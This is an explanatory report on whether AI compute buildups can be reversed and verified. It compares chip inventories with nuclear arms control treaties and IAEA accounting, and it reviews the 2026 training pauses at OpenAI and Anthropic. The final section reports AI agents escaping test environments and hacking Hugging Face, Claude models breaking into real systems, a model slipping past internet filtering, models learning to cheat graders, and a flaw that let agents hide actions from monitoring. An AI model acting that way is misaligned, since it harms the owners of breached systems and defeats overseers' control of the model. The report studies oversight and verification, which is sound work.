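# Reversing and verifying compute buildups in AI competition

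## What AI developers accumulate, and what reducing it would mean

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use for artificial intelligence (AI): the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power that runs them. In the 2020s companies and states have accumulated it very fast, partly because their rivals were doing the same. That has prompted proposals for competitors to stop the buildup together and, in some versions, to cut what they already own. For this to work, the parties must be able to reduce their existing compute, or at least stop using it for the work that worries their rivals. They must also be able to check on each other, since each may have good reasons to secretly keep some compute.

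### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models use. This arithmetic is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. Most AI chips can do both. A training run has a total size in FLOP because it ends, while inference continues for as long as customers use the model. *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, published by Construction Physics, gives about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for training OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 and about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4, almost 10,000 times as much.

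Because chips differ in speed, computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than numbers of chips. The unit is named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the industry's hardware from company accounts, analysts' figures and satellite images. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

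H100-equivalents measure performance on paper, and they fit training better than inference, where memory and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, while its capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew by a factor of 4.6. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same work, Nvidia's Blackwell generation makes up half of peak performance and about 73% of inference capacity. The inference index measures calculated potential, and in a check on one real model, a top Blackwell chip reached only about half of its calculated figure. Still, two parties with equal H100-equivalents may be able to run very different numbers of copies of a model.

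The case for building more compute when a rival does starts from the scaling laws, the observation that models improve as developers train larger ones on more data. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that technology executives conclude from this that whoever has the most compute will have the best systems and take most of the profit. A developer that believes this can't safely keep its compute constant while a competitor doubles its own. The record so far gives the belief some support. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mostly because the machines got bigger.

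AI developers accumulate compute partly because of rivalry, but also because customers want more inference than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand as growing much faster than capacity. An agreement among rivals would remove the fear of falling behind, but it would not remove this demand.

### How much there is, and who has it

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including more than 13 million from Nvidia, according to Cottier (2026), *Largest AI Data Center*. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, Nvidia sold 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That implies sales of about 4.5 million that quarter across all the makers Voronoi includes.

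Those quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their late-2025 level, the world stock would reach roughly 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 and 42 million by the end of September. These projections rest on uncertain sales figures, for which most of Epoch's 90% intervals span about a factor of two. At this pace, retirements of old chips barely change the total, since two years of shipments make up most of the stock.

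AI compute is concentrated in both ownership and location. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the total at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

The companies that train the most capable models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership:

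| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the world total at that date. An agreement that bound only these five developers would have left around 14 million held by others, much of it by companies that rent out compute. Every developer in the table except SpaceXAI could have given up a fifth of its chips and stayed within the error interval of its estimate.

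Single sites have grown faster than the total. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824. These power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, because Amazon's own chips do less arithmetic per megawatt than Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch puts at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, implying about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2.

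### What could be undone

Chips and buildings are the visible part of the buildup. Their owners can take them out of service as fast as they can cut the power, but they can also restore capacity quickly. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that xAI, now SpaceXAI, built the first Colossus from scratch in 122 days. Its successor went from no capacity in September 2025 to 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. Other sites have taken longer, such as Meta's Hyperion, which had no computing capacity in December 2024 and still had none sixteen months later.

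Developers can change the share of their compute stock that goes to training without altering their data centers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A ban on large final runs would therefore restrict less of the stock than the word "training" suggests, unless it also covered experiments. Developers can move chips between inference and R&D largely by rescheduling work, but this may not apply to the compute that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may not control that compute and so may be unable to use it for research.

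TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If output kept to its trend, chip factories delivered about as much computing capacity in the first nine months of 2026 as the world had accumulated by the end of 2025. Destroying the whole 2025 stock would then have delayed the buildup by about nine months, unless production stopped as well. Idle factories can restart, but losing one would be far harder to make up for, because there are so few and because successive generations of chips already compete for the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, as the think tank IFP points out.

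Models and methods are the part of the buildup that nobody can reverse. A model's weights are a file, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. In mid-2026, the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. No agreement can recall every copy of a published file. A developer could delete weights it had kept private, but it would struggle to prove to a rival that no copy remained. Methods are even harder to remove, because people remember them. A cut in compute would limit which models developers could build next and how many copies of today's models could run at once, but a developer that restarted after the cut would still have everything it had learned.

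### Five degrees of reversal

"Reducing compute" can mean at least five things, and they differ a great deal in how fast a party could go back on them.

The mildest option is to stop training. This is a pause, because developers keep their chips. They also save the state of a run as it proceeds, so they could resume within hours or days. The pauses of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic were of this general kind.

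A developer that stops adding chips can continue its current training, but its computing capacity stops growing. It can resume orders at once, though Epoch assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between the sale of a chip and its going live. If the developer had also stopped building data centres, it would have to wait for those too.

A developer can move chips to other uses, such as serving customers or scientific work, and still earn revenue from them. If it keeps control of the chips, it can move them back in days. A lease to an outside user is harder to reverse because the chips are committed until the contract ends. The effect of a lease also depends on who the user is. SpaceXAI rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, for example, which moves compute from one AI developer to a competitor.

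Switching off chips costs more than taking warheads out of service, because chips earn their owners money while they are in use. It is also easy to reverse. Chips left in their racks could probably be running again in hours or days. If the owner has moved them to storage, reinstalling them should take roughly as long as installing new hardware, which is weeks or months.

Of the five ways to reduce compute, only destroying chips would force a party to buy replacements to regain its capacity. How long that takes would depend on how quickly factories can make new chips and how many other buyers are waiting. The party would still have its buildings and power connections.

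Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents, a little less than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Half the chips are used for training and related research, and half serve users. The developer applies each measure to the training half, except the freeze on new chips, which covers the whole company. It later attempts a breakout, which is a secret or open move to resume what the agreement forbids. The installation times below are Epoch's, and the shorter ones are rough judgements.

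| Measure | In training under the agreement | Available for training within days of a breakout | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | 0 | 1 million | Hours to days |
| Stop adding chips | 500,000 | 1 million | About 6 weeks to 6 months from new orders to working chips |
| Move training chips to inference | 0 | 1 million | Days, or the length of a lease |
| Switch training chips off | 0 | 1 million, or 500,000 if the chips are in storage | Hours to days in the racks, weeks to months from storage |
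| Destroy training chips | 0 | 500,000 | About 6 weeks to 6 months after purchase, plus any wait for supply |

In the row for destruction, the developer destroys every chip it trained on. Within days, it could be training on 500,000 H100-equivalents again, as many as before, by turning its customers away and using the chips that served them. At peak speed, those chips could perform all the arithmetic of GPT-4's training in about six hours. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, but even at a third of it the job would take less than a day. Replacing the destroyed half of the developer's chips would take about 11% of what the world's chip makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

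When compute is growing quickly, stopping purchases can limit a developer's stock more than destroying half of it. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents destroyed half of them but kept buying enough to quadruple the rest, it would have 2 million a year later, compared with 1 million if it had destroyed none and stopped buying.

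## How nuclear arsenals were counted and cut, and how chips differ

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, cut their missile forces while inspecting each other's remaining weapons. No other pair of rivals has done this on such a scale. They became good at counting missiles, bombers and launchers, but rarely checked how many warheads the other side kept in storage or whether it had dismantled any.

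### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their arsenals without inspections. The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped long-range missiles and missile defences, and each side checked the other by national technical means. These are a state's own instruments for observing another from a distance, such as satellites and radar. Soviet negotiators had turned down inspections because they feared espionage, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a review of how states have checked nuclear agreements. SALT I limited launchers, not warheads, because satellites can count silos but can't count the warheads inside a missile.

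Three later treaties added inspectors.

| Treaty | What it covered | Ceiling for each side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Zero | 2,692 missiles destroyed by mid-1991: 846 American, 1,846 Soviet |
| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Both sides under the ceilings by December 2001 |
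| New START (2010) | Long-range missiles and bombers, and deployed warheads | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, 800 launchers and bombers in all | Both sides declared in 2018 that they had met the ceilings |

All three worked in much the same way. Each side began by declaring the location and dimensions of every missile, launcher and bomber that the treaty covered. The detail made lying harder. If a state declares 30 missiles at a base and inspectors find 31, one visit disproves the declaration, whereas they would have to visit most of the state's bases to disprove a national total.

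The two sides then updated these lists and reported each missile they destroyed. They also exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, which helped each side work out how many warheads the other's new missiles could carry. START I banned encrypting or jamming these signals, apart from 11 exceptions a year. Satellites monitored the rest of each country. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets, and sometimes they had to open the roofs of shelters so that satellites could see inside.

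Inspectors visited only declared sites, while satellites and spies searched for secret ones. Quotas ranged from 10 to 28 visits a year across the three treaties, and New START allowed 18. Inspectors mostly counted objects and measured them with simple tools. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors instead counted the warheads directly, after the hosts opened the front of the missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads to hide their design.

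The INF Treaty and START I also provided for continuous monitoring at a total of three missile assembly plants. About 30 foreign monitors lived beside each plant and never went in. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a gate they watched, where they could measure it, weigh it or X-ray it. Negotiators left continuous monitoring out of New START, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

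Under the INF Treaty, a country eliminated a missile by burning, crushing, cutting up or exploding it while inspectors from the other side watched. The country could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance system. START I required countries to demolish silos and cut up bombers, and to leave the remains in the open, visible to satellites.

New START also let owners convert a launcher or bomber so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons, which led to a dispute. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, gives Russia's 2018 count as 527 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,444 warheads, and 779 launchers and bombers in all. Russia claimed that the United States had met its ceilings only by leaving out 101 converted systems, including 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers. It said it couldn't confirm that these conversions would be hard to reverse.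 The same objection would be more justified against a developer that claimed to have moved its chips from training to inference, since it could move them back in days.

### The warheads outside the limits

None of the three treaties required either side to dismantle a warhead. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* puts the two arsenals at around 4,000 warheads each. New START's ceiling of 1,550 covered only deployed warheads. The other roughly 60% of each arsenal was in storage or on short-range weapons, and inspectors did not count it.

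Both governments could accept this because a warhead needs something to carry it, and missiles and silos take years to build and are easy to see. The gap still mattered because both had missiles with room for more warheads. Experts cited by Reuters thought each side could deploy hundreds of warheads above the old limit within a couple of years.

In this respect, a chip in a warehouse resembles a stored warhead, and a data centre with power and cooling resembles a silo. Data centres would be much easier to count than stored chips. But the response window, the time a rival has to act before a breakout succeeds, would shrink to the weeks or months it takes to reinstall stored chips.

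### New START since February 2026

Inspections under New START ended well before the treaty did. Russia stopped taking part in them after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). It suspended its participation in the whole treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after they expired. President Trump never formally replied. He called New START a badly negotiated deal and wanted a new one that included China. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026.

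Two days later, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither government confirmed it, and in August the Russian newspaper Kommersant found no dialogue under way. Its article *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia would stay within the old limits if the United States did, and that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, knew of no US breach. So both countries may still be observing the limits, even though the inspections and the legal obligation have ended. Satellites can still provide evidence of this for silos and submarines, but without inspectors neither side can directly count the warheads on the other's missiles.

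In October the Kremlin's spokesman called the lack of any treaty extremely dangerous and urged talks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contains no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

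China has about 600 warheads and has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Trump said the Chinese had asked him whether he would give up 2,000 warheads. Xi's statement for the summit left out this condition, though it is unclear whether the omission was significant. One party to a working two-country limit stopped wanting it because a third country was building up its arsenal. An agreement on compute that left out a fast-growing developer or state could fail in the same way.

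### Nuclear material as a set of accounts

Missile treaties deal with finished weapons, while a separate system covers the nuclear material used in them. That system applies mainly to countries that have promised never to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, runs it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

It works like bookkeeping. Each facility lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency compares these lists with its own measurements and with outside information, including open sources. In its simplest form the balance is:

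missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60, ships 40 and ends with 517 has 3 kg unaccounted for. Some of that may be measurement error. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of the amount needed for one weapon, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a weapon could be made with an eighth to a half of that. The agency usually inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to detect a diversion before the state could finish a bomb.

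Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they seal containers, install cameras and take random samples. If a state has tampered with 5% of its containers, each random check has a 95% chance of missing the problem, but 45 checks reduce the chance of missing it to 10%. The IAEA's standard for the most sensitive material is a 90–95% chance of detection. The number of checks needed depends on the share of containers tampered with and hardly at all on the size of the stock, which helps with verifying chips.

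For chips, the significant quantity might be the computing power needed to repeat GPT-4's training in 100 days. That is about 3,700 H100-equivalents running at a third of peak speed, or 0.3% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. If the owner had replaced that share of the chips with dummies, about 750 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one, provided inspectors could recognise it. Chips are also easier to account for exactly than plutonium in powders and solutions, because they come in whole units.

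Krawec nonetheless rates the feasibility of a hardware inventory of this kind as low, because it needs a central authority that can compel companies to report. This requirement is a serious obstacle to a worldwide system but matters less between two states, since Washington and Moscow organised their missile inspections without an international agency.

Accounts cover only the material a state has declared. Until the 1990s the IAEA had little power to look for undeclared material, and Iraq came close to a bomb using buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The programme became known only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a country's safeguards agreement that lets inspectors visit nearly any location, with some qualifications. The agency still relies on tips from national intelligence services to know where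 to go. An agreement on compute would also need a way to search for hidden data centres.

### Baker's review of the record

Baker reviewed how often nuclear verification had missed serious violations, doing most of the work as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. The review covers agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. It relies mainly on treaty texts, a textbook on safeguards, and reports by the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

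For each kind of nuclear agreement, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. These systems were IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, inspections under the INF, START I and New START treaties, and a global network of about 300 sensor stations that detects nuclear tests. Weaker systems did fail. Safeguards without the Additional Protocol missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

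The clean record rests on very few attempts to cheat. The only allegation of serious secret cheating under the three missile treaties came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile. Neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than the limits allowed. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme with the Additional Protocol in force, and it denies doing so. With so few cases, a mediocre verification system could look perfect. One that caught only half of all serious violations would still have a one in eight chance of catching three in a row.

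Successful cheating might also have stayed secret. Baker thinks this is unlikely for nuclear weapons, because states usually want others to know about them, for deterrence or prestige. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because a developer could keep a model secret for years and still benefit from it, for instance by using it in research.

Baker concludes that, with two preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI training on large numbers of specialised chips would be no worse than those that states managed in the nuclear case. The first is a method of checking chips that protects secrets, resists sabotage and doesn't cost too much, such as a tamper-evident log of what each chip has done. The second is a limited inspection system, set up early and with legal room to grow. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all declared nuclear facilities, and from intermediate-range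 missiles to long-range ones. Improvements that needed only a majority vote at the IAEA came years sooner than those that national legislatures had to ratify.

The second preparation may be too slow for chips. About 25 years passed between the IAEA's first comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol. If a chip inspectorate took even five years to extend its powers and the buildup kept its pace, almost all the hardware it had to inspect would have been made during those five years. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) therefore proposes short cycles of joint testing before any treaty, in which government agencies, AI laboratories and chip makers find out what each method can detect and what information it gives away.

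### Warheads, uranium and chips

| | Warheads and missiles | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 |
| Size | A missile fills a silo or a very large truck; a warhead is much smaller | A chip on its board fits in a briefcase; a large cluster fills whole buildings |
| Detectability | Satellites see silos; nuclear material emits radiation | Chips emit nothing distinctive; large data centres draw visible amounts of power |
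| Supply chain | Weapon-usable material is the hardest part to obtain | One company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading chip |
| Civilian value | None for warheads, though uranium fuels power stations | Very high |
| Ageing | Decades, with maintenance | Years of working life, but much faster loss of relative value |
| Replacement | Years for new missiles; hundreds of stored warheads within a couple of years | About 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 |
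| What a count reveals | Possession, which the treaties limit | Possession, but not use |

There are far more chips than warheads, but inspectors can deal with much of that difference at declared sites by checking a sample. The small size of chips is a bigger problem, because a few thousand can leave a building in ordinary lorries. Chips also have civilian uses, which makes every limit more expensive to accept, since idle chips earn nothing.

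World computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a hidden stock of chips equal to 10% of the total shrinks to about 4% after one year and 1.5% after two, so old caches soon stop mattering. If an agreement stopped the growth, however, the hidden chips would keep their share, so hiding chips gives a cheater the largest advantage under an agreement that everyone else obeys.

An agreement to destroy chips would also need monitors to watch chip production, much as monitors did at the missile plants. The chip monitors would have few factories to cover.

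The last row of the table matters most. Counting a base's missiles gives an inspector the number the treaty limits, but counting chips shows only how much the owner could compute. To find out whether the chips trained a new model or served customers, the inspector needs logs, network measurements or similar evidence. The missile treaties are therefore a good guide to agreements that cap or destroy chips. They help much less where developers keep their chips running and promise not to train new models.

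Uranium looks like a closer match because it also has civilian uses. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare it with compute in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Their general case for governing AI through compute is that it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain.

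The supply of chips is easier to control than that of uranium, but chips are easier to detect only in large quantities. Inspectors in Iran found particles of processed uranium in samples from three suspected sites, whereas chips leave no such trace in a room after they are removed. Both are physical goods that an owner can lock up, but a customer can rent and use a chip from another continent, which is impossible with uranium.

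The analogy between nuclear material and compute is weaker for limits on quantity. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, but better algorithms let developers build a stronger model with the same number of FLOP. A ceiling on training compute therefore becomes less restrictive over time unless the parties keep lowering it.

The nuclear analogy fails for chips because an inventory cannot show how they were used. To make a bomb from declared uranium, a state has to remove it or enrich it further, and either act leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Computing does not alter a chip, so a developer could train a forbidden model on declared chips and the inventory would still balance.

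### What else an inspector learns

Checking how chips are used requires looking further into a data centre, which raises an older arms control problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that reassures one side can also help it win an arms race or a war, as Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

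A state and its rival can agree on verification only if the least access that would convince the rival that the state is complying would not make the state too vulnerable. This condition is fairly easy to meet for missiles in silos, because satellites provide much of the access and the owner couldn't hide the silos anyway. It is harder to meet for mobile missiles, which survive by being hard to find, because a current list of their positions would be a list of targets. START I dealt with this problem by letting either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis.

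In early 1963 the superpowers failed to reconcile the two limits. They were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The visits would have provided assurance, but also opportunities for spying. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

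According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not results from seismology. In a hypothetical year with 50 tremors that remained ambiguous, one of them a bomb, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding the bomb and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious sites, which would raise both figures. Even so, it would be hard to say why 14% was adequate and 6% was not without knowing how much risk of exposure would deter a cheat.

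Technical evidence sometimes made agreement harder. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles its seismic signal, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban could pick the assumptions that made cheating look easy and insist that any remaining doubt was too much. Daley expects the same fight over how large a secret training run a compute verification system must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability.

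A big data centre is about as visible as a missile silo, but much of what goes on inside it is legitimate and secret. An inspector who wants to know whether a training run stayed below a threshold may ask for chip counts, network layout, traffic records and workload details. From these, the inspector could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites work for the military or intelligence services and so would be targets for sabotage or bombing in a war.

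The soft covers in New START show that the parties can sometimes verify a fact without revealing related secrets. For chips, the equivalent would be hardware that proves cryptographically how much training it has done without disclosing the model or the data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that such methods would hold against a hostile state. Better analysis can also make verification harder, because the software that detects a forbidden training run may also deduce a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking compliance data. The inspected side then shares less, which leaves the other side with more doubt and leads it to ask for more.

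All of this assumes both sides want an agreement. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to let a rival monitor it as it pulls ahead.

In 1963 the two governments banned only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance, in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and went on testing underground. An agreement that covered only large training runs, which are the easiest to see, would leave a similar gap, because developers can also improve a model's performance by giving it more compute during inference.

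## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their training for safety reasons. No agreement with a rival required them to. The first pauses followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and it found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe OpenAI's response, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. Both companies paused work again in the autumn.

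| Developer | What it stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted; OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September |
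| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August; some environments were still awaiting review |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Both resumed |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | Still in force in early December |

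### What the developers stopped

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The tasks, tools and grader make up an environment. Models sometimes learn to cheat the grader. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named their environments as a source of the trouble. Anthropic told Axios that it had used its pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes that isolate models from other systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

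OpenAI's first response covered more than training. It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to an August report by Fortune (2026).

The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws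 and resumed training after 11 days. It also called off the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said no incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

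### What happened to the chips

In their posts of August and early September, neither company said whether it had idled any chips, given any up or moved any to inference. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety, which could mean staff, chips or both. The agents that tested OpenAI's defences in September ran on chips, so at least some of its research compute stayed in use during the pause.

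It is also unclear whether Anthropic's November delay freed any compute. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects. Amodei's statement about the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives dates and reasons but doesn't mention chips. One reader commented that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would now use the compute for their later training stages. In that case, the delay would be part of a normal cycle and would free no compute.

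OpenAI trained Astra, which it released in September, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, in its largest run until then, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the run it held back in August was the same size, and each GPU did the work of two or three H100s, the hold affected 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is 11–17% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and probably a smaller share of what it had by August.

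The world's compute also kept growing. At 2.6-fold a year, it grows by about 3% in 11 days and 12% in six weeks. A developer whose own compute grows at that rate has more hardware at the end of a pause than at the start.

Restarting does not seem to have been difficult. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat, then continued from an earlier saved copy. OpenAI's August delay came from security and alignment work, and nothing in its account suggests it had to wait for hardware.

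The new safeguards may have a more lasting effect on compute than the pauses did. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to monitor its most capable models during training and testing, and it estimates that this takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, the models themselves would have about a sixth less inference compute. But a developer can make up the difference by buying more chips.

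### Who could check

OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it was over, and in that post the company named no outside party that had confirmed the pause. Anthropic said METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would review the incidents, but it did not say METR would check the pause itself.

METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

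Outsiders have little evidence for Anthropic's delay beyond the company's own word. The blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. However, on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches believes the schedule really did change, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

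Better evidence could come from embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with access like an employee's. METR's researchers have looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and they should have a reasonable chance of noticing a large secret training run. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Secrecy limited nuclear inspections in a similar way.

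A rival relying on satellites would learn even less, because if OpenAI moved chips from a paused run to other work, its data centres would look the same from above and use about as much power.

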